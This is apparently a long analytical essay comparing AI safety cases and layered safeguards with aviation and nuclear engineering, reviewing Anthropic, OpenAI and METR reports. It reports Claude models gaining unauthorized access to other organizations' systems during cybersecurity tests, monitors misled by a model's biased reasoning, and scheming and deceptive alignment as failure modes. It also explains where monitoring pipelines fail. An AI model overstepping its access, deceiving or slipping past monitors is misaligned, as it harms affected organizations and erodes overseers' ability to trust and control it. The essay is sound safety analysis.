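For $p = 0.01$, this is about 5%. The company therefore has good reason to think the success rate is below about 1%, provided the attempts were independent and typical of what attackers would do. But if the public makes 10,000 such attempts, almost 100 would succeed at a rate just under 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

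### Targets, mitigations and red teams

One of Khlaaf and Myers West's three objections is that AI developers use safety cases to set targets rather than to show that a system meets them. In safety engineering, engineers set the target first, then use the safety case to argue that the system meets it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives this objection some support. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, for example that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge which arguments are adequate.

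Anthropic does set a numerical criterion for AI that speeds up AI research. It will treat a model as having crossed the threshold if, among other conditions, AI progress reaches double the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective compute, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But this capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable once a model has crossed it.

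Khlaaf and Myers West also object that developers treat safety cases as mitigations, or measures that reduce risk. A safety case may show that a filter works, but it does not itself stop anyone from misusing a model. For example, Anthropic's table of recommendations puts the demand for a strong argument in a column headed "Mitigations", and Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 discusses safety cases under deployment mitigations. Google DeepMind's framework also requires a company governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release, which is how a safety case should work. In practice, the wrong label does little harm if someone really does withhold approval when the argument is poor.

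The third objection is that developers have replaced hazard analysis with red-teaming. Hazard analysts start with the system and its surroundings and work systematically through the ways each part could fail or interact badly with another. Red-teamers attack a finished model in whatever ways occur to them. Their results can support a branch of a safety case, as the 300 failed attempts did, but cannot show that the case has all the branches it needs. For example, prompting a chatbot will not reveal that the case overlooks the theft of the model's weights.

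This last objection was probably fairer to the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 than to recent work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes specific pathways to catastrophe before assessing them, and one of its main claims is that this list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic devotes only about two of the report's 186 pages to that claim, but critics can now argue about whether the list is complete, which nobody could do with red-teaming results alone.

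### Safe by design or safe because nothing went wrong

Feakins and colleagues' more basic complaint is that alignment safety cases, their term for the versions that frontier AI researchers have developed since 2024, come too late. An engineer starts a safety case when development begins and updates it until the system goes out of service. Most of the AI versions are arguments about release, which developers make once they have a finished model and have failed to find anything seriously wrong with it.

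They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." Engineers do test engines by firing birds at them, but that test is one step in a long argument that the aircraft is safe. For an AI model, a similar argument would include what the developer left out of the training data, which training methods it rejected as too risky, and what it does when a problem appears after release.

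Feakins and colleagues also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. In the chatbot example, this would mean concluding that the public is safe directly from 300 failed attempts. Feakins and colleagues object to another influential proposal, which would eventually turn safety cases into fixed standards, because it would remove the flexibility that safety cases are meant to allow.

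To fix this, they propose that the developer list the hazards, try to eliminate each one, and then reduce the likelihood or severity of those it can't eliminate. A named "risk owner" must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires operators to keep reducing risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The developer records all of this in a hazard log, which the safety case draws on.

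They sketch how this might work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these weapons from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove everything relevant. Developers can then train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Since that method is imperfect, they can also train the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The risk owner has to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users, which training on human feedback can cause.

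Feakins and colleagues then draw a full safety case as a tree. The main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a given setting. The claim branches into two dangers, weapons-related output and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Each branch divides into controls during development, at release and after release, and each control has a slot for evidence.

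The slots contain placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful output. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it omits the hardest part, which is showing how much a safety measure reduces risk. Engineers usually know roughly how much a thicker beam or a second pump reduces the chance of failure. AI developers can filter training data and measure the effect on a test, but they know much less about whether the result carries over to uses they did not test. A developer could therefore follow the procedure, fill in every slot, and still have a weak case.

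The repair would still make some weaknesses harder to hide. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research that cut a measure of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A press release would report only that reduction, whereas a hazard log would require someone to sign for the scheming that remained.

### The Nimrod

Britain had a failure of this kind with an aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped during the refueling and reached a hot-air duct.

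BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". A careful safety case would have caught the danger from the duct. When BAE presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it did not make this clear to the ministry.

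Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years. When everyone already assumes a system is safe, a safety case becomes paperwork to confirm it. He wrote that the safety case system had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could make the same mistake.

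Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is true, but the Nimrod safety case was supposed to be a proper one too, and an experienced manufacturer wrote it under established military standards. Adopting the full engineering practice would therefore not protect an AI company whose staff had already made up their minds.

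The Nimrod's crew died partly because of how three organizations behaved, and that behavior would have mattered more with a more dangerous machine. The accident is therefore also evidence against the view, which Feakins and colleagues find in work by Hilton and colleagues, that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for weak AI systems.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases" focused on the main dangers. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. They note that an influential AI proposal has since reused the term for something reviewers would read alongside a safety case, and that the International AI Safety Report has repeated the suggestion.

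### Anthropic's argument under review

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good test of the charge because it is close to a safety case in form and outsiders have examined it. In one part, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, or unintended goals and habits in a model, is low. The argument is mainly about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and another that Anthropic calls Model 2.

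Anthropic makes eight main claims in its argument, including that the models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act covertly, that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also claims that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. A separate part lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

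Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using an internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", for reasons that concern different parts of the argument.

They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends mostly on the claim about covert ability, which better models will undermine first. A case that depends on a model's limited abilities has to be made again for each stronger model. In its own policy, Anthropic allows a case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, and expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions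 and evidence about models' tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious fault in a safety case, because a reassuring result means little if a dangerous model would have produced it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. An assessment clears 95% of safe models, but also 80% of dangerous ones. After it clears this model, the chance that the model is dangerous is

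$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.086$$

In an invented example, passing an assessment lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8.6%. If the assessment cleared just 5% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. In the first case, someone could accept that the risk is low and still think that the assessment did little to establish it.

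Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This weakens the claim that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model in time. It also means that a careful reader of the public version would have come away with too favorable a view.

Anthropic's report supports its claim that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and an alignment assessment. In two of these claims, Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely", and in the other two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion only if they would not all go wrong for the same reason, but a model that hid its aims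 from every test could make more than one of them misleading.

The misalignment argument would not meet the standard of a flight readiness review. Reviewers there ask whether the team has shown that the system is safe enough, and METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic was probably right but had not shown it.

### Why a faulty argument is better than an assurance

Defenders of the practice can fairly reply that METR could find these faults only because Anthropic had written its argument down. If the company had just announced that its models were safe, a critic could have doubted the announcement but not identified which step was wrong.

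In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. In its review, METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

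METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report since the model's release that it had automated a key field. That last piece of evidence is legitimate, but it did not exist when the decision to release the model was made. Relying on it is also a milder form of the reasoning that misled the people responsible for the Nimrod, who took an uneventful record as a sign of safety.

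Anthropic has revised its arguments under this kind of pressure. METR (2026) reviewed a February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and then a second version that it received on March 3. Written arguments also let readers see how a company's judgment changes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic then considered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". By August 2026, it rated the similar risk of misalignment "low", an increase that a general promise of safety would have hidden.

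The reports also contain facts that hurt Anthropic's case. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several from August. Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and in one instance unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. It had also put considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Since monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, critics have a reason to doubt some of Anthropic's other evidence.

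The reply shows that published arguments are worth having, but not that a weak one is enough for a release. Outsiders can correct an argument only if they read it closely and in time. The Nimrod's safety case was also a written argument with an independent adviser, and its errors went uncorrected until after the crash. METR found serious faults in Anthropic's reports, so on this point Anthropic's process worked better. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare, and almost four months had passed by the time the review appeared.

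## Do layered AI safeguards amount to defense in depth?

AI companies rarely rely on a single safeguard when they release a model. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and restrict access to its weights. Whether these layers amount to defense in depth depends on how likely they are to fail at the same time.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that no single fault in a civil aircraft may lead to a "catastrophic failure condition". A separate rule requires such a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Even if an engineer calculates that a valve will fail only once in a billion hours of flight, the aircraft may not depend on that valve alone, because the calculation could be wrong.

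Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a single fault is enough to make a system act dangerously. Its flight software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time and did not compare them, so the second gave no protection. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

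Backup systems are not enough if one event can disable them all. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, with separate pumps and fluid, so that its pilots could lose two and still steer. On July 19, 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. Parts of all three systems ran through the tail, and the damage drained them all. The crew steered toward Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

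### What a shared cause costs

Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous attempt in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. The shared cause accounts for 0.02 of the 0.1, which leaves 0.08 for failures that remain independent. The chance that all three fail is then about

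$$0.02 + 0.08^3 \approx 0.0205$$

or one in 49, roughly twenty times worse. Extra layers do little to repair this:

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

However many layers a company adds, the common cause still defeats them all one time in 50. Reducing the fraction of failures that have a common cause helps much more than adding layers. If only a twentieth of each layer's failures had one, three layers would fail together about one time in 171.

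The difference grows with repeated attempts. Over 100 separate attempts, safeguards that fail together one time in 1,000 have about a 10% chance of letting at least one through. If they fail together one time in 49, the chance is about 87%. The real chance may be higher, because attackers do not try things at random. Anyone who finds the shared weakness can also use it again.

### From no mention to a company principle

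In a paper for a late 2024 conference on the commitments companies had made in Seoul, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the company and national frameworks they had examined mentioned defense in depth or diversity among protections. The frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model itself, for example by fine-tuning. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". If nobody fully understands how a model works, it is odd to make everything else depend on a correction inside it.

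Anthropic, at least, was already using the phrase. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for a "defense-in-depth strategy" with four layers, a version of which it put into use the following May. The layers were:

- controls on who gets which kind of access;
- filters that check prompts and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring that examines answers in more detail;
- rapid repairs when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its restrictions.

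The phrase has since become common. OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core principles and describes it as "safety through redundancy". OpenAI promised reports on its safeguards "consistent with our principle of defense in depth" when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In July 2026 it announced in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had rebuilt the safety system for a long-running internal model "around defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring". Later that year, Anthropic wrote of "our defense-in-depth approach", in which secure infrastructure is "only one of several necessary layers of defense". The science journalism site Foom reports that Microsoft's safety documents also state an intention to use defense in depth.

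The companies now address defense in depth, so critics object instead that a company can list its layers without showing that they fail independently. OpenAI explains that with layered defenses, "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". The same was true of the three hydraulic systems on Flight 232, which all failed together. OpenAI adds that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps", which is the right kind of claim, but it does not estimate how much the gaps overlap. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objects to the assumption that ordinary defense in depth will be enough for models at the High threshold, and probably even for those at Critical.

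One of OpenAI's requirements comes close to aviation's no-single-fault rule. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the separation between its research computers and the internet. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that "a single compromise" of a task or supporting service does not by itself open a way out to the internet. The requirement covers only one hazard, and OpenAI has to judge for itself whether the design meets it.

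### Seven techniques and their weak points

The most detailed study of overlap among AI safeguards is *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, released in October 2025. Dung and Mai (2025), who work in philosophy and machine learning, chose seven techniques that aim to make a model safe through its training or design:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer.
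- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** an AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it.
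- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger AI.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They picked seven such conditions and considered how each would affect each technique, reasoning from how the technique works and from published findings. They ran no experiments and measured no failure rates. Their summary table gives these results:

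| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, in money or performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
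| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

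RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization fit most easily into how companies already train models, and they share five of the seven conditions. A company that used all three would still have every gap that RLHF alone leaves. For example, all three depend on someone or something judging the model's work, so they work less well if good work is as hard to recognize as it is to produce.

Other combinations look better. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization, so at least one of them would still work under most of the conditions in the table. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure conditions, but both would be expensive, and a company that adopted them might fall behind its competitors. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects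 could more easily afford them.

They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from existing ones over a more reliable technique that fails in the same ways. Suppose a company has a filter that misses 10% of attempts. If it adds a similar filter that misses only 5%, all of which the first filter also misses, the pair will miss 5%. If it instead adds a cruder safeguard that misses 30% but fails independently of the first, the pair will miss only 3%.

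### How much the overlap proves

Each entry in Dung and Mai's table shows only that a technique could fail under a given condition, so techniques that share a condition may not fail together. The table would look the same whether a condition was certain to defeat three techniques or gave each an independent 30% chance of failing. If that condition holds one time in ten, all three techniques fail one time in ten in the first case, but with a probability of $0.1 \times 0.3^3 = 0.0027$, or about one time in 370, in the second.

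Some of the table's entries are also questionable. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but warn in the accompanying text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They also call dangerous generalization a key weakness of representation engineering in one passage but leave it out in another. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain, and expect later evidence to change it.

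Foom reported that the techniques companies apply do not satisfy defense in depth and, in some foreseeable situations, tend to fail at the same time. This is a stronger claim than Dung and Mai's paper establishes. Three of the paper's seven techniques were untried on leading models or existed only as proposals. Dung and Mai also chose to leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which they considered promising additions because they work so differently from the seven techniques. A real company's safeguards include several of these.

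The paper does show that the question had received little attention. Dung told Foom that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what a defense-in-depth approach to safety means, and he was surprised that two academics were the ones doing it. An aircraft maker could not leave this analysis to outsiders, because it must show its regulator that no single fault leads to catastrophe.

### Safeguards outside the model

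Partly dependent layers are still worth having. In the earlier example, three layers with a shared cause failed one time in 49, about a fifth as often as a single layer. OpenAI's more modest claim, that stacking safeguards will "reduce the odds" of something slipping through, is therefore sound unless the layers fail in exactly the same cases.

A stronger reply is that many of the companies' layers are outside the model and so may fail for different reasons. A clever prompt may get past a model's training, but it won't help a stranger pass a background check for special access or unlock the server that holds the weights. Such measures answer much of Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint about the henhouse.

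Anthropic has published a little evidence on how such layers overlap. It investigated incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three main ones:

- Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably.
- The filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents.
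- The filters that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two.
- New monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed one.

Three incidents are far too few to estimate how independent the safeguards are, but comparing several safeguards on the same cases is how one would measure it. The filters would have stopped an incident that the reasoning monitors missed, so those layers did not share every weakness. But the reasoning monitors missed it because the model's biased reasoning misled them, so both the model's training and a monitor meant to back it up failed because of the same fault.

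A safeguard also protects only the places where it runs. Anthropic's filters were off during the tests, as is normal for such tests, and the test environment was less isolated than Anthropic had intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer gap, when contractors' traffic lacked one layer for eleven months, so that layer's chance of failure for that traffic was 100%, however well it worked elsewhere.

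### Counting the layers

Even a list of working safeguards can overstate how many layers there are. In OpenAI's newer monitoring system, lightweight detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable AI investigators. This limits the system's computing power to roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors. But the investigators receive only what the detectors pass on, so if the detectors miss 10% of harmful actions, the system will miss at least 10%, no matter how many investigators are added. The later stages mainly weed out false alarms, so they should not count as extra chances to catch an attack.

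Several safeguards can also miss the same problem because they all check the same thing. OpenAI found that controls that check one action at a time can allow every step of a sequence whose outcome nobody would have approved. More controls of the same kind would not have helped much, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session. When it replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is an improvement, though OpenAI tested the redesign on the kinds of failure that had prompted it.

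The companies' growing reliance on AI to guard AI may create a larger common cause of failure. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", and hopes this will let its monitoring, alignment and security all keep up with more capable systems. It would also make all three depend on the same technology. Bloomfield and Rushby call a second component "diverse" if engineers developed it independently of the original. A monitor that a company builds from its own models, using similar data and methods, is hard to call diverse in that sense. Anthropic recognizes a version of this danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research consider whether AI systems could have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety.

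A separate monitor is also less useful if an AI's work becomes as hard to check as to produce. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and debate, which Dung and Mai studied, share this weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked component that watches a more complicated one, for cases where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. For example, a few readings of temperature, pressure and flow can show that a reactor is in trouble without anyone modeling every detail of its core.

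Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless favor diverse protections. They have little doubt that diversity makes a system more reliable overall, but they find it very hard to say by how much, or to give assurance that it helps in a particular case. They write that it "probably increases safety significantly, but not so much confidence in assurance". A company that adds a different kind of safeguard therefore probably makes its model safer, but it can't multiply the safeguards' failure rates together and use the result in a safety case.

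An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 taught software engineers that programs written separately can still fail together. Students at two universities worked independently to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

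AI companies could run a similar test on their safeguards. Suppose testers try the same 1,000 attacks on each of two layers separately, and each layer lets 100 through. If the layers were independent, about 10 attacks would get past both. If 40 do, the pair lets through four times as many attacks as it would if the layers were independent, and the company can look for what those 40 have in common. The company would then be measuring whether the layers are independent instead of assuming it, though only for the kinds of attack tested.

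## Could AI companies supply the models and test data that aircraft makers rely on?

A company that runs 1,000 attacks against its filters learns how often those attacks get through. To estimate how often the whole product will cause harm over years of use, the company must also know what the product will encounter and why the product behaves as it does. Aircraft makers start gathering that knowledge long before they test anything.

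### Eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical software for decades, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The table's middle column mostly follows their autopilot example. The last column gives the obstacle for an AI model that people can use for almost anything.

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The airplane, the weather, the sensors and how they fail | Customers connect the model to things its developer has never seen |
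| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the airplane's altitude within a set range | Help with almost any task |
| 3. Find the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | Hazards depend on the use |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Acceptable failure rates; no single fault may cause a catastrophe | Nobody has agreed on acceptable rates |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | A fire extinguisher deals with one hazard but adds another, because it can fail | The list of hazards is incomplete |
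| 6. Specify how the system works | Written control rules | Training produces the behavior, and no document describes it in detail |
| 7. Build the system and verify it | Code review, analysis and tests | Nobody can trace most behavior to its cause |
| 8. Argue that the whole is safe | An assurance case, a broader form of safety case | Every gap above weakens the argument |

Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system built on machine learning, because engineers do not understand in detail how a learned model works. Steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where people will use it. A hospital that wants a model to check drug orders can describe its wards, its staff and the ways an order can go wrong, but the developer cannot do this for every customer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave the early steps to whoever builds the application. Similarly,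 the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at step 7. They trace all the modern failures to step 5, sometimes caused by mistakes in earlier steps. The two 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern, since Boeing had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Aviation therefore has the most trouble with step 5, which depends on thorough knowledge of the system's surroundings. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly lack that knowledge.

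"Guaranteed safe" AI is a research program that tries to supply some of the missing engineering. It would combine a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. The British research agency ARIA funds a related form of it. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the approach but say it covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. It does not explicitly cover hazard analysis, the check on the requirements, or the overall case, which they consider the hardest and most failure-prone parts.

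### Safe AI or safe use of AI

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concludes that developers should build systems that use AI safely and stop trying to make AI itself safe. Engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works. They don't know exactly how a learned model works, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and put checks around it.

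This works best when AI does only part of the job. In a self-driving car, a learned model may recognize pedestrians while ordinary software controls the brakes and checks the model's output. Engineers can use the specific purpose to work out what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and therefore how dependable each part has to be.

The advice is harder to follow for an assistant that writes software, does research and operates a computer. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is difficult to specify or check for such a system, and that the checker will probably need AI too. The assistant could also do harm by working well, for example by giving a competent answer to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Frontier AI safety frameworks mainly address these cases, so the argument is strongest for systems that the frameworks mostly leave out.

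Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote in October 2025 that superintelligence was remote and that attention to existential risk was a distraction. A year of rapid progress has made that forecast harder to defend, but their case for outside checks does not depend on it. More capable models make such checks more necessary and harder to build.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Step 4 requires numbers. For a failure that would cause a catastrophe, the usual target in civil aviation is less than one in a billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. European certification guidance explains the figure. Serious accidents had historically occurred about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed system faults one serious accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily,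 that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and split the allowance equally:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, and the target for the aircraft as a whole is looser. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they will fly 90 million hours in total. A failure that occurs on average once in a billion hours has about a 9% chance of happening at all in that time.

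AI companies could copy the division by 100, but aviation calculated its starting rate from accident records. There is no history of AI catastrophes to calculate one from, so someone would have to choose the rate for AI.

Equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a valve that relieves dangerous pressure, needs a different kind of target. Engineers ask how often it may fail when an emergency comes. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the standard scale, whose grades engineers call safety integrity levels, or SILs:

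| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a plant expects dangerous pressure once a year, and its regulator will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The plant's safety valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, or 0.02% of the time, which calls for safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

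A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot does a similar job but may have to do it far more often. If a chatbot receives 10,000 such requests a day, a filter that fails 0.01% of the time, at the lenient end of SIL 4, will let through about one a day. To use this scale, a company would therefore have to estimate both how many dangerous requests it receives and how many the filter catches.

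### Figures for acceptable AI risk

Khlaaf and Myers West include the scale to show what AI developers leave out. A developer might claim that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it does as well as an average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgment that people's tolerance for deaths caused by autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than for deaths caused by human drivers.

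None of the five company frameworks that the MIRI writers examined in 2025 gave a figure for acceptable risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one that December in a comment published with the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. He wanted proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. He complained that they admitted to risks of one in ten or even one in three.

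Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said three months earlier that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Spread evenly over 25 years, that would be about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit. But Amodei was forecasting and did not say that 25% was acceptable.

Russell's figure happens to match the stricter of the two levels that Starr proposed for nuclear power, a design target of $10^{-8}$ deaths per person per year. If losing control of AI killed everyone, each person's annual risk would be the same under both, and a world of eight billion people would average 80 deaths a year. But Starr's target could mean a few small accidents each year, while Russell's would mean a 1 in 100 million chance each year that all eight billion people die. Anyone who gives extra weight to events that kill many people at once, as Starr's societal scale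 does, should want a lower limit than Russell's.

### What a clean record proves

A numerical target is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it. The calculation for the chatbot that withstood 300 attacks works for any number $n$ of independent trials and any failure rate $p$. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set the chance of no failures to 5%:

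$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, fewer than one in 20 sets of $n$ tests would show no failures. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

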